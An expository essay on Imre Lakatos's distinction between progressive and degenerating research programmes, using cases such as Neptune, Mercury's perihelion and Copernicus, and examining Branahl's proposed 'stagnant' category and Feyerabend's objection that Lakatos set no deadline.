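# Progressive, degenerating and stagnant research programmes: Lakatos's distinction and the proposal for a third category

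## How Lakatos described research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used the term "scientific research programme" around 1970 for a series of theories that share central claims and that scientists develop by the same guiding rules. Newton's theory of gravitation was his favourite example. Lakatos held that one should judge whole programmes rather than single theories, and that a good programme is one that leads scientists to facts nobody expected. He called a programme progressive when it does this and degenerating when it does not.

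By Lakatos's standard, a line of research seems to have failed if it has produced no new confirmed facts for decades, even if nobody could have tested it and the people working on it made no mistake. In 2024 Johannes Branahl proposed a third, neutral category for such cases, "stagnant". Whether it is needed depends on what Lakatos's two categories, progressive and degenerating, measure, and therefore on what he meant by a research programme.

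### The problem he took over from Popper and Kuhn

Karl Popper, whose *Logik der Forschung* appeared in 1934, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Its defenders should say in advance which observation would make them give it up, and then do so if that observation comes. But good scientists often keep theories that a strict follower of Popper's rule would have rejected at the start. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, points out that when Newton published his *Principia*, astronomers already knew that the theory could not properly explain the motion of the moon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) adds the case of Copernicus. If the earth circles the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones in the course of a year. Nobody detected this shift until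 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus's book, and by then astronomers had long accepted that the earth moves.

Lakatos (1968) argues in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that it is a mistake to equate refuting a theory with rejecting it. A theory is refuted when it conflicts with an accepted observation, but scientists rarely reject it until they have a better one. Kepler's elliptical orbits contradicted Descartes's theory that whirlpools of fluid carry the planets round, but people did not abandon that theory until they had Newton's.

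It can also be unclear which theory an observation refutes. Lakatos imagines that the Jodrell Bank radio observatory reports satellites circling a distant radio star in positions that contradict our best theory of gravitation. The report relies on a theory of how radio telescopes work. The contradiction therefore shows that the two theories cannot both be right, but logic alone does not settle which to change.

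Popper was less crude than this makes him sound. He wrote himself that nobody can ever produce a conclusive disproof of a theory, and Lakatos, who sorted Popper's views into three positions of increasing sophistication, presented his own account as an improvement on the third. (Popper disliked the treatment and protested that he was not a Trinity.)

Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher of science, drew another lesson from the stubbornness of scientists. In his account, they spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework, or paradigm, that they do not question. When a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues doubt the scientist's skill rather than the paradigm. A community adopts a new paradigm only in rare periods of crisis. Lakatos accepted much of this as description, but he rejected the consequence he saw in it, that a change of paradigm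 is a kind of religious conversion, a matter of group psychology, with no standard by which the new paradigm is better than the old. Kuhn thought that Lakatos had only restated Kuhn's own view in different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Lakatos, arguing that he offered standards of appraisal where Kuhn had offered psychology, and that he expected several programmes to compete at almost any time.

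Lakatos therefore needed an account that lets scientists hold on to a theory in trouble and still says when holding on has stopped paying.

### The parts of a programme

Every research programme has a hard core, the central claims that those working in it agree not to give up. In Newton's programme these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt surrounds the hard core. It is a large and changing collection of auxiliary hypotheses about such things as the masses and positions of the planets, the bending of light in the atmosphere, and the behaviour of the instruments. The belt connects the hard core with observations, since an astronomer cannot work out where to point a telescope from Newton's laws alone. When a prediction fails, scientists change something in the belt so that they can keep the hard core.

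Two sets of rules govern work within a programme. The negative heuristic is the rule that a failed prediction must not count against the hard core. The positive heuristic guides researchers on which problems to tackle next and how to change the protective belt. Lakatos illustrates it with Newton's work on planetary motion, which began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. Newton's third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he had both revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, without any forces between them. Next he gave the bodies size, which raised mathematical difficulties that, according to Lakatos, delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. He went on to spinning and wobbling bodies, and then let the planets pull on one another.

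No observation forced the early steps in this sequence. Newton knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them. Good theorists can work for years on a programme with a rich positive heuristic while paying little attention to the data, and Lakatos thought this perfectly rational. Work on a programme may therefore continue through a long period without new evidence.

### A planet off its course

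The discovery of Neptune shows all the parts in use. William Herschel had found the planet Uranus in 1781, and over the following decades astronomers noticed that it was straying from the path they had calculated for it. Call Newton's laws *N*, the known positions and masses of the bodies *I*, and the assumption that nothing else disturbs the orbit *C*. The reasoning then runs:

1. If *N*, *I* and *C* are all true, Uranus will be at position *O*.
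2. Uranus is not at *O*.
3. So at least one of *N*, *I* and *C* is false.

Logic alone does not show which assumption to give up. The negative heuristic ruled out rejecting *N*. The positive heuristic suggested looking for another body whose gravity could be pulling the planet off its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently gave up *C*, supposed that an unseen planet lay beyond Uranus, and used the errors in Uranus's predicted path to calculate where the new planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, searched near the position Le Verrier had sent him and found Neptune within about a degree of it. The hard core survived, and the motion of Uranus, which had been a problem for Newton's theory, became evidence for it.

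Such rescues can also fail. Lakatos tells an invented story in which a Newtonian explains a planet's unexpected path by proposing a second, unseen planet. Astronomers build a larger telescope and find nothing. The Newtonian then proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, but a satellite finds no cloud. He next suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, and that fails too. Any of these proposals would have counted as a triumph for Newton's theory if it had succeeded, but none of the failures is treated as a refutation. Part of this pattern occurred in the real case of Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. He again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched there for a planet they called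 Vulcan, but it does not exist.

### Why the unit is a series of theories

When Le Verrier proposed a planet beyond Uranus and matter inside Mercury's orbit, the two hypotheses were of the same kind. Each reconciled Newton's laws with an observation that seemed to conflict with them and gave astronomers a place to look. Someone who examined only one of the hypotheses and the observation it was meant to explain could not have told whether it was a good hypothesis or a bad one.

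For this reason Lakatos appraises a sequence of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each made by changing something in the protective belt of the one before. He judges T₂ by what it adds to T₁ besides removing the difficulty. He says it is a category mistake to call a single theory scientific, unless one means that it is an advance on its predecessor. A programme can do well even though every theory in it sooner or later turns out to be false, which is why refutations worried Lakatos so little. For example, the sighting that confirmed the theory with Neptune in it also refuted the earlier theory without Neptune.

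The theories in a series must also be connected to one another. Suppose someone adds an unrelated guess about the breeding habits of eels to Newton's theory. The combination predicts more than Newton's theory did, and if the guess is right, some of the addition is confirmed, but nobody has learnt anything about gravitation. Lakatos knew this objection as the tacking paradox. He answered that an addition must be connected with the original theory more closely than by the word "and", and he admitted that this brings back a requirement of simplicity, which he had hoped to do without. The shared hard core and the positive heuristic supply most of the connection. An astronomer following Newton's programme has a reason to look for an unseen mass, but not to study eels.

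### What counts as a novel fact

The distinction depends on what counts as a new, or novel, fact. Lakatos began with a strict definition, under which a fact is novel if it was unexpected when the theory predicted it, either because existing knowledge made it improbable or because a rival programme ruled it out. The best examples are facts that people might never have observed without the theory's prediction. These include the existence of Neptune and the bending of starlight near the sun, which astronomers set out to measure during an eclipse because Einstein had predicted it.

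The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an older usage in which a prediction is a consequence of a theory that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation is one that somebody had. Predictivism is the view that predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do. Lakatos took an extreme form of it, on which "the only relevant evidence is the evidence anticipated by a theory". John Stuart Mill had found even the milder form absurd. John Maynard Keynes argued that how probable the evidence makes a theory can depend only on the theory and the evidence, not on when the evidence was found.

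Lakatos replies that a clever enough theorist can adjust the protective belt to fit any known fact, so a good fit with known facts may show only the theorist's cleverness. This is a strong argument against crediting a theory with facts that someone tailored it to fit, but not against crediting it with old facts that it fits without tailoring.

Mercury's orbit exposed the gap. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, accounted for the motion of Mercury's perihelion without an unseen planet, and physicists have generally regarded this as one of the theory's great successes. But astronomers had known about the motion for more than half a century, so by the strict definition it was not novel and Einstein should get no credit for explaining it.

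Lakatos had already met a similar problem with Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which yielded a formula for hydrogen's spectral lines that Johann Balmer had published decades earlier. He first argued that Bohr had predicted something new, because Balmer's formula described spectral lines and Bohr's result described the energies of electrons in their orbits. This standard makes novelty far too easy to achieve. Almost any theory describes old facts in its own terms, so a theory patched together to fit them would earn the same credit as Bohr's.

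Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, found a better solution in 1973, and Lakatos adopted it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the amended definition, a fact is novel for a programme if it meets two conditions:

- no rival programme predicts it;
- either nobody knew it beforehand or, if somebody did, the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it.

Under the amendment, an old fact supports a programme if the theorist did not use it to build the programme. Balmer's formula counts in Bohr's favour, because Bohr had set out to explain why atoms are stable. Mercury's orbit counts in Einstein's favour if he did not design his theory around it. The encyclopedia concedes that the amendment may look like a repair made to save Lakatos's theory from an awkward case, but judges it an improvement.

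Lakatos overstates the case when he says that Mercury's perihelion played no role whatsoever in the original design of Einstein's theory and that the exact solution came as an unexpected present from the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild. *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments*, a historical study, notes that Einstein connected the final theory with Mercury right away. He could do the calculation quickly because he and his friend Michele Besso had already done it for earlier versions of the theory, as MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* recounts. So Einstein had the figure in mind while he was working. Mercury's perihelion can still count as a novel fact if we say that he used the figure to check his theories and did not choose their basic principles in order to get it. But the distinction is a fine one, because a theorist who discards the versions that don't match a number and keeps the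 one that does has made some use of the number. Applying the distinction also requires knowing how the theory was developed, which may take letters and notebooks as well as published papers.

The paper on Copernicus that Lakatos wrote with Zahar shows how much the definition of a novel fact can matter. Copernicus's book appeared in 1543. Lakatos says that its programme had no novel fact in the strict sense until the phases of Venus were confirmed, which he dates to 1616. It had several from the beginning in Zahar's sense. One is that the planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. This follows at once if the earth is itself a planet that overtakes others and is overtaken, whereas earth-centred astronomy had to add special devices to reproduce it.

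The argument for this second verdict is weaker than it looks. Lakatos and Zahar support it with an imaginary history in which two astronomers who don't know of the backward motions propose simple circles round the sun and simple circles round the earth. The real Copernicus knew of the backward motions, and Ptolemy's real system was much more than simple circles. The thought experiment shows that the facts come out of the sun-centred model without adjustment, but not that Copernicus built the model without them in mind.

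Still, if Zahar's sense is right, the programme's first empirical success came seventy-three years earlier. The choice of sense also matters for any programme whose experiments cannot yet be carried out. Such a programme can have no empirical success in the strict sense until somebody makes a new observation, but in Zahar's sense it can have some before then if it explains known facts that its rivals do not predict and that its builders did not build into it.

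## What "progressive" and "degenerating" mean when no results arrive

Lakatos gave his most careful definitions in his long 1970 paper "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes". They determine what he has to call a programme that keeps making predictions nobody can yet test, and that label is harsher than much of what he wrote around them.

### The definitions of 1970

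Take again a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each a modification of the one before. Lakatos assumes that each theory keeps at least the unrefuted content of its predecessor. He then defines four terms:

- A series is **theoretically progressive** if each new theory predicts some novel fact that its predecessor did not.
- A theoretically progressive series is also **empirically progressive** if observation has confirmed some of this new content, so that each new theory leads to the actual discovery of a new fact.
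- A series is **progressive** if it is both theoretically and empirically progressive.
- It is "degenerating if it is not".

(He calls such a series a "problemshift", and explains in a footnote that "theoryshift" sounded dreadful. In the second half of the paper he mostly speaks of research programmes, which succeed if they lead to a progressive problemshift and fail if they lead to a degenerating one.)

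A series is progressive exactly when it is empirically progressive, because only a theoretically progressive series can be empirically progressive. Whether it is progressive therefore depends on confirmed predictions. A degenerating series is defined as one that is not progressive, so every series is exactly one of the two. Lakatos repeats the point in his paper on Copernicus, writing that a programme "is either progressive or degenerating". Under these definitions as they stand, the two categories cover every programme, although Branahl (2024) holds in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* that they do not.

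Lakatos's definitions apply only to a series of theories. If the people working in a programme stop producing new theories, there is no problemshift to judge, so the programme is neither progressive nor degenerating. But a programme whose theorists keep producing new theories while its experimenters have nothing to do is degenerating, because its series of theories has no confirmed novel predictions.

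### Refuted and untested predictions

A prediction is confirmed when somebody has tested it and found it correct. It can lack confirmation either because it failed a test or because nobody has tested it.

The return of Halley's comet, one of Lakatos's favourite examples of a novel fact, was an untested prediction for fifty-three years. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to argue that the comet of 1682 would come back around the end of 1758. (Lakatos says that Halley calculated the return to the minute, but Halley gave only a rough date.) Halley died in 1742, and an amateur astronomer in Saxony saw the comet on Christmas night 1758. Astronomers could do nothing to test the prediction sooner. Newton's programme had plenty of other successes in those years. But if a programme had made only predictions of this kind, the definitions would have put it in 1750 in the same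 class as a programme whose predictions had all turned out false.

The table sets out the combinations.

| Does each new theory predict a novel fact? | What has happened to the predictions? | Verdict by the 1970 definitions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Observers have confirmed some of them | Progressive | Newton's programme, with the return of Halley's comet among its successes |
| Yes | Experimenters have refuted all of them | Degenerating | The Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory of 1924 |
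| Yes | Nobody has been able to test them | Degenerating | Copernicus's programme, as regards the phases of Venus, before the telescope |
| No | There is nothing to test | Degenerating | Earth-centred astronomy, as Lakatos describes it |

In 1924 the physicists Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average when atoms and light exchange it, not in each exchange. The theory was bold and made definite new predictions, which experimenters soon tested. According to Lakatos, all of them failed. He takes the theory from Popper as a beautiful example of one that meets the theoretical half of the standard but not the empirical half. In 1936 Robert Shankland published an experiment on the scattering of light that seemed to support the discarded theory, and Paul Dirac welcomed it back. Physicists at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen then repeated the experiment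 and rejected Shankland's result. The episode shows that a refutation can be reopened, but both sides in 1936 had measurements to argue about.

If Venus circles the sun inside the earth's orbit, it should pass through a full set of phases like the moon's. These are too small to see without a telescope, so Copernicus's followers could not test this prediction in the programme's first decades. Lakatos says that the programme was "certainly theoretically progressive".

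Another Copernican prediction, the yearly shift of the nearer stars, is harder to classify as refuted or untested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the long failure to detect it as an apparent refutation. Lakatos remarks, however, that the prediction was only qualitative, because Copernicus did not know how large the planetary system was and so could not say how big the shift would be. An astronomer who sees no shift with the naked eye has ruled out a large shift but has not tested for a small one. So whether a prediction counts as refuted or untested can depend on how definite it was, as well as on the instruments available. This makes it difficult to sort programmes by that distinction, though it does not remove the distinction.

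The difference matters because only a test gives a reason to think worse of a theory. One can put this in terms of probability. Let H be a theory and e a result that H makes more likely than it would otherwise be. If an experimenter looks for e and finds that it does not occur, the theory becomes less probable:

P(H | not e) < P(H)

If nobody has looked, and the reason has nothing to do with whether H is true, the probability stays where it was:

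P(H | e untested) = P(H)

The condition fails, for instance, if theorists keep revising a theory whenever a test comes near, so that its predictions stay out of reach. Lakatos would not have argued this way, since he agreed with Popper that every scientific theory has probability zero whatever the evidence. But the same contrast exists in his own terms, because a refuted prediction, unlike an untested one, shows that something has to change in the programme's current theory or in the theories behind the observation.

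Lakatos did not always distinguish carefully between failed and untested predictions. In 1970 he described one class of ad hoc hypotheses as those that predicted novel facts but "completely failed". In 1971 he described the same class as hypotheses whose new content nobody has confirmed, which includes untested ones.

### The passages that soften the verdict

Three passages in the same paper show why Lakatos did not judge young or unlucky programmes as severely as his definitions alone would imply.

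In the first of these, he separates the two tests by how long they take. One can generally check at once, by logic, whether a new theory predicts more than the old one, but finding out by observation whether any of the additional predictions is true "may take an indefinite time". He doesn't say what to call the programme in the meantime, and the definitions allow two readings.

On one reading, "confirmed" means confirmed so far. Whether a programme is progressive or degenerating then depends on its record to date, and can change without anyone in the programme doing anything differently. The invention of the telescope could turn Copernicus's programme from degenerating into progressive. This reading also makes every programme degenerating on the day it begins. If we count only facts that were unknown when theorists predicted them, general relativity was degenerating from 1915 until the eclipse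 observations of 1919, which nobody would say.

On the other reading, "confirmed" means confirmed at some time, past or future. An untested programme is then already progressive or degenerating, but we do not know which. This reading avoids disparaging programmes merely because their results have not arrived, but it also means that nobody can apply the word "degenerating" to them.

Lakatos mostly writes as if "progressive" and "degenerating" describe a programme's record so far. He asks, for instance, that the scores of rival programmes be on public display at all times. But in a footnote he says that some people might cautiously call a programme's early, sheltered period "pre-scientific" or "theoretical", and recognise it as truly scientific only retroactively, once the programme starts to produce novel facts. These are the closest he comes to names for the state of waiting for results.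 He does not make that state a category, and he applies the names only to young programmes.

The second softening passage concerns the word "scientific". Lakatos says that we accept a series as scientific only if it is at least theoretically progressive, and that we reject it as pseudoscientific if it is not. The natural reading is that theoretical progress is enough. If so, he had drawn two lines in 1970, and they make three classes:

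1. series that predict nothing new, which are pseudoscientific;
2. series that predict novel facts without any confirmation, which are scientific but degenerating;
3. series with confirmed novel predictions, which are progressive.

A programme whose predictions have not yet been tested therefore has a better standing than one that only explains things after the event. But it has the same standing as the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater, whose predictions had failed.

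Lakatos uses "scientific" too loosely for this passage to support a third category. Two pages earlier he had made confirmation part of what it takes for a theory to be "scientific", and in a 1973 radio lecture he contrasted "a scientific or progressive programme" with "a pseudoscientific or degenerating one", as if the two distinctions were the same. The passage does show that he saw a difference in merit between predicting something and predicting nothing, even before any results were in.

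In the third passage, Lakatos relaxes the demand for confirmation. As worded, the definition requires each new theory to lead to the discovery of a new fact. For a whole programme, every step must still add new predictions, but observation need only confirm some of them "every now and then". Lakatos calls this an intermittently progressive empirical shift.

Suppose a programme produces five theories, each predicting something new, and observers confirm predictions of the second and the fifth. The series is degenerating by the original definition, because the third and fourth theories led to no discovery, but progressive by the relaxed standard. Lakatos wanted the relaxed standard so that scientists could rationally stick with a programme through a run of apparent refutations, and it works equally well when there is a run of experiments that nobody can do. But he does not limit how long the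 gaps can be, and the word "intermittently" does not help a programme that has not yet had its first success.

### What "stagnating" meant in 1971

A year later, in "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions", Lakatos described the two states again. A programme is progressing, he wrote, as long as its theoretical growth anticipates its empirical growth, meaning that it predicts novel facts with some success. It is "stagnating" if its theoretical growth lags behind its empirical growth, so that it only explains facts after they have been discovered, either by chance or by a rival programme that predicted them.

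Lakatos adds "degenerating problemshift" in brackets, so stagnation and degeneration mean the same thing here. Branahl reads the passage this way too, and notes that "stagnation" is a reproach here. He believes that Lakatos used the term only once, but it also appears, with the same meaning, in the sentence before, where Lakatos announces "criteria of progress and stagnation within a programme".

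Lakatos's 1970 account of the last years of Bohr's programme on the atom shows the condition he had in mind. The programme's formula for the spectra of molecules made of two atoms contained the square of a whole number, *m*², but measurements contradicted the formula. Bohr's followers replaced *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1) only because it fitted the measurements. Unexplained pairs of lines in the spectra of metals such as sodium led to further repairs. Experimenters were producing new facts faster than theorists could deal with them, and Lakatos says that the degenerating phase had set in. Wave mechanics, a rival programme that Louis de Broglie began in 1924, then explained what Bohr's followers had patched and made a new prediction, that a beam of electrons would behave like a wave.

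Branahl calls a programme "stagnant" when it has plenty of theory but no new facts because it cannot test its predictions. This is nearly the reverse of what Lakatos called stagnating, as when Bohr's followers in 1924 had too many facts and too little theory.

A programme with no new facts to explain may fit neither half of the 1971 formulation. It is not progressing, because it has made no successful predictions. Lakatos plainly means that discovery should follow theory at least some of the time, so it is not enough for theory to run ahead. Nor is the programme stagnating in his sense, because there are no discoveries for its theory to lag behind or explain after the event. Some programmes in this position may also have failed to explain old, well-known facts, and one might say that these lag behind in an ordinary sense. Programmes without such a backlog fit neither half of the 1971 wording,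 a gap that the 1970 definitions do not have.

It would be a mistake to make too much of this. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, Lakatos says that he is defining these terms only crudely and sends the reader back to the 1970 paper for the more elaborate version. Where the two differ, the earlier definitions are the ones he stood by. (He also tightened the standard in one respect in 1971. A programme that does predict novel facts is still degenerating if its theorists arrive at them by patching, without a coherent plan from the positive heuristic.)

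The cruder wording is still useful as evidence of what Lakatos thought was wrong with a degenerating programme. In the radio lecture he says that theorists in such programmes make up theories only to accommodate known facts. His example is Marxism, whose early predictions failed and whose later theorists explained each failure afterwards. In the paper on Copernicus he says that an adjustment to deal with an anomaly is ad hoc, and the programme is degenerating, unless the adjustment also predicts some new fact. In all these places the fault is that theorists produce the theory after the facts are known. A programme that has made its predictions in advance and is waiting for somebody to test them does not have this fault.

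### A gap in logic or in application?

The 1970 definitions are coarse, though they have no logical gap. "Degenerating" covers a programme whose predictions have failed, one that makes no predictions, and one whose predictions nobody has tested, and the word suggests decay in all three cases.

Readers of Lakatos often create the gap between "progressive" and "degenerating" themselves by explaining "degenerating" more narrowly than he defined it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition correctly, then explains that a programme degenerates if its theories make no novel predictions or if the novel predictions they make turn out to be false. By this explanation, a programme with only untested predictions is neither degenerating nor progressive. Branahl quotes a similar summary by the philosopher Alan Chalmers, who says that degenerating programmes repeatedly fail to lead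 to novel phenomena. The dispute is over whether a programme has "repeatedly failed" if nobody could test its predictions. These summaries are probably closer than Lakatos's definition to what most people mean by "degenerating".

Lakatos also hesitated to apply his own definition. By that definition, and in the strict sense of a novel fact, Copernicus's programme was degenerating until 1616, but Lakatos writes that it was "not fully progressive". (He does find signs of degeneration in Copernicus's great book, but his reason is that Copernicus could recover many of Ptolemy's results only by patching.) He is just as reluctant about Enrico Fermi's theory of radioactive beta decay, published in 1933 and 1934, which relied on an undetected particle, the neutrino. Lakatos says that in 1936 nobody could have found any serious sign of a progressive shift in it. By his definition, that would make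 the programme degenerating, but he says it is very doubtful whether it was progressive or degenerating even between 1936 and 1950. Some of his doubt concerned the measurements, since the early ones contradicted Fermi's theory. But he clearly did not think that a lack of confirmed predictions settled the matter.

The problem therefore lies in applying the term "degenerating", which Lakatos used in two senses. In the first, it means only that a programme has no confirmed novel predictions. This is true of an untested programme, so the definition needs no repair, though the word is perhaps too harsh. In the second, it also implies that something has gone wrong inside the programme, and the definition then leads us to fault some programmes without evidence.

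Lakatos thought of scientific merit as a matter of degree, so he might have replied that choosing between two labels was never the point. In the 1970 paper he measures progress by the degree to which a series of theories leads to the discovery of novel facts. In lectures at the London School of Economics, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he spoke of "a continuous scale" on which zero stands for a pseudoscientific theory and higher values for theories that are scientific to a greater or lesser degree. Such a scale removes the sharp boundary and allows a programme to move up or down over the years, but it does not separate refuted programmes from untested ones. If the measure is the number of novel facts that a programme has led people to discover, a programme that has failed ten tests and one that has never been tested both score zero.

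## How long a programme may go without success

A programme that has had no success so far may still succeed later, so anyone applying Lakatos's standard needs to know how long to wait. Lakatos deliberately set no number of years or failed predictions after which scientists should give a programme up. Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that the standard was useless without such a limit.

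### Why Lakatos set no deadline

Lakatos used the phrase "instant rationality" for the hope of reaching a final verdict on a theory as soon as the evidence is in. He found this hope in most earlier philosophies of science. Some philosophers wanted scientists to prove their theories before publishing them. Others hoped that a machine could work out at once how probable the evidence makes a theory. Popper's cruder followers expected a theory to fall as soon as the experts agreed on an unfavourable result. In his 1970 paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos argues from the history of physics that sound verdicts take much longer.

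One of his examples is the search for the ether, the invisible medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. If the earth moves through the ether, there should be an "ether wind" at its surface. In 1881 Albert Michelson looked for this wind and did not find it. He concluded that he had refuted Augustin Fresnel's theory, in which the ether stays at rest, and proved George Stokes's, in which the earth drags the ether along. Hendrik Lorentz then showed that Michelson had miscalculated and that Fresnel's theory predicted an effect only half as large. Michelson repeated the experiment with Edward Morley in 1887 and again found almost nothing. Lorentz accounted for that result too, by supposing that bodies change their dimensions as they move through the ether.

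Physicists came to regard the 1887 experiment as the great refutation of the ether only about twenty-five years later, when Einstein's relativity had made successful predictions of its own. Michelson's 1907 Nobel Prize was for his precision instruments and the measurements he made with them. The meaning of the 1887 result depended on how two programmes fared afterwards, which nobody could have known at the time. Even in 1970, Lakatos would not call the matter closed, because he thought the ether might still return as part of a new theory.

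Lakatos gives a further reason for patience with young programmes. An established rival has usually explained most of the known facts already, so a new programme that explains them again gets no credit for novelty. The kinetic theory of heat, for instance, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades before 1905. Lakatos therefore proposes asking whether the new programme would count as progressive if its rival did not exist. If it would, he thinks scientists should shelter it "for a while". He doesn't say how long that is, but in his 1973 radio lecture he allows that a young programme may need decades before it has any empirical success.

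This protection covers only a programme that has explained something but did so after a rival. A programme with only untested predictions fails the test, because it would still have no confirmed facts if its rivals were removed.

Lakatos was patient with old programmes as well. A programme can recover from a defeat if its theorists produce a new version that predicts more than the old one and someone confirms part of what it predicts. He had once believed that every programme reaches a "natural saturation point", but by 1970 he used the phrase only ironically, because nobody can foresee what theorists will invent. He said that talented people can keep an old programme going for a long time with new predictions, even if none of the predictions succeeds.

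Lakatos sets no deadline. He thinks there is sufficient reason to reject a degenerating programme only if a rival explains everything the programme had successfully explained and predicts more. Taken strictly, this means that a programme with no better rival should never be rejected, however bad its record. Musgrave and Charles Pigden, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lakatos, doubt that he meant this. He seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism whether or not anybody had a better theory of where capitalism is heading.

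### Feyerabend's dilemma

Feyerabend agreed with much of this. In "Consolations for the Specialist", his essay in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, he defends a "principle of tenacity", by which scientists should choose the most promising theory and stick to it through considerable difficulties. One of his reasons is that a new theory is often ahead of the other sciences needed to test it. To test Copernicus's theory, astronomers had to rely on theories about the atmosphere, the motion of bodies and the working of telescopes and eyes. Nobody could expect all of these to improve at the moment when Copernicus published. Feyerabend had no quarrel with waiting, then. His complaint was that a standard as patient as Lakatos's no longer does the work of a standard. The argument runs:

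1. What looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. Lakatos's standard can therefore guide a decision only if it comes with a time limit.
2. If there is a time limit, scientists who obey it will sometimes abandon programmes that would have recovered. Lakatos had criticised crude falsificationism for discarding good theories too soon, and the same criticism now applies to him.
3. If there is no time limit, the standard never requires anyone to stop. Someone who may wait can always ask, "why not wait a little longer?"
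4. So the standard is either open to Lakatos's own criticism or empty.

Feyerabend thought that Lakatos had made his standards empty and was keeping them as a "verbal ornament". He developed the argument in *Against Method* (1975), which he dedicated to Lakatos as a "Friend and Fellow-Anarchist". In Musgrave and Pigden's summary, on the strict reading, grant-giving agencies would also stop funding degenerating programmes. They compare the lenient reading to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone.

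The third step resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something less. Lakatos could not use the easy reply, which is that a distinction can be clear without a sharp boundary. We can tell children from adults, for example, though there is no exact day on which a child becomes an adult. Similarly, two years without success might be plainly too few to condemn a programme and two hundred plainly enough. But this reply requires a reason to stop after two hundred years, and Lakatos denied that there is one when he wrote that a programme's defeat is never inevitable.

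The second step is hard to resist, because programmes are sometimes wrongly judged to be degenerating. Musgrave and Pigden recall that in 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, judged the programme that explains group differences in IQ by environment to be degenerating, but that James Flynn's findings put it ahead thirteen years later.

### Appraisal without advice

Kuhn had made a similar demand, saying that Lakatos must give criteria that people can use at the time, or else he has told us nothing. In a note to his 1971 paper, Lakatos replies to both critics that he does give such criteria, and that anyone can inspect a programme's record to date. He does not give firm advice about what to do next, and he accuses Kuhn and Feyerabend of confusing such advice with criteria for judging a programme. On his view, philosophers of science no longer supply rules for solving scientific problems,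 only standards for judging the solutions that scientists have already found. He compares this to the difference between saying that something is good and saying that somebody ought to do it.

Lakatos allows a scientist to stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, "and even after", provided the scientist does not deny its poor public record and is not deceived about its chances. He sees nothing irrational in playing a risky game, and says that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". Musgrave had asked him in a letter when dogmatic loyalty to a programme stops being rational, so that historians should look for a psychological or social explanation of it. Lakatos names no point in time, but distinguishes honest from dishonest loyalty. By his rule, a physicist could rationally go on working on the ether as long as he admitted that Einstein was ahead.

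This answers only part of the dilemma. The standard is not empty, since a scientist who hides a programme's failures breaks it. But the rule governs what scientists say about their programme, and Feyerabend asked how long they should keep working on it.

It is also doubtful that Lakatos can appraise programmes without giving any advice. He calls it risky to stay with a degenerating programme, which makes sense only if a programme with a poor record is less likely to succeed in future than one with a good record. In that case, a scientist who wants success has a reason to switch to a programme with a better record, though perhaps not a decisive one.

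Lakatos partly recognised this problem. He admitted that his methodology needs an "inductive principle" to connect what scientists accept and reject with the truth, and that without one science would be merely a game. A similar principle is needed to connect a programme's past with its prospects, and his appraisals would then imply advice about whether to pursue it.

Lakatos did not separate appraisal from advice in 1970 either. In a footnote to his paper in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, he defines rejecting a programme as deciding "to cease working on it", so an objective reason to reject a programme is also an objective reason to stop working on it. In the same paper he gives scientists sensible advice, telling them not to discard young programmes too early and that the sooner competition starts, the better for progress.

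Lakatos died in 1974, before Feyerabend's *Against Method* appeared. They had planned the book as half of a debate, and Lakatos was to write the other half. Feyerabend later suggested that Lakatos would have had an answer to his argument. Musgrave and Pigden are sceptical, because Lakatos had seen drafts of the argument for about six years, and in his surviving letters to Feyerabend he cheerfully threatens to demolish him but never replies to the argument itself.

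### Journals and funders

Lakatos allows scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, but immediately adds that they can do so "mostly only in private". He thinks editors of scientific journals should refuse to publish their papers, and research foundations should refuse them money. In a footnote, he adds that these decisions will sometimes be controversial and call for common sense. He compares editors and funders to a jury and the philosopher to the judge who directs it, and says there must be a possibility of appeal.

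In this passage Lakatos gives advice, in any ordinary sense of the word, to the people who decide whether a scientist can publish and get paid. He declines only to advise the individual scientist. The passage is hard to reconcile with Musgrave and Pigden's account, in which he declines to tell either scientists or grant-giving agencies what to do.

The first half of Feyerabend's dilemma then applies again, because a programme that loses its journals and its funding has little chance of recovering. The loss would most harm programmes that are expensive to test, since experimenters need equipment, while theorists can carry on with paper and spare time. An experimental programme could lose the means to test its predictions because nobody had confirmed them yet.

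Lakatos justifies the rule by saying what he expects the rejected papers to contain: either "solemn reassertions" of their authors' position or verbal adjustments that absorb unfavourable evidence. This reason does not apply to papers that make new predictions nobody can test. Lakatos makes no exception for such papers, but his reason suggests a milder rule that would let editors publish them.

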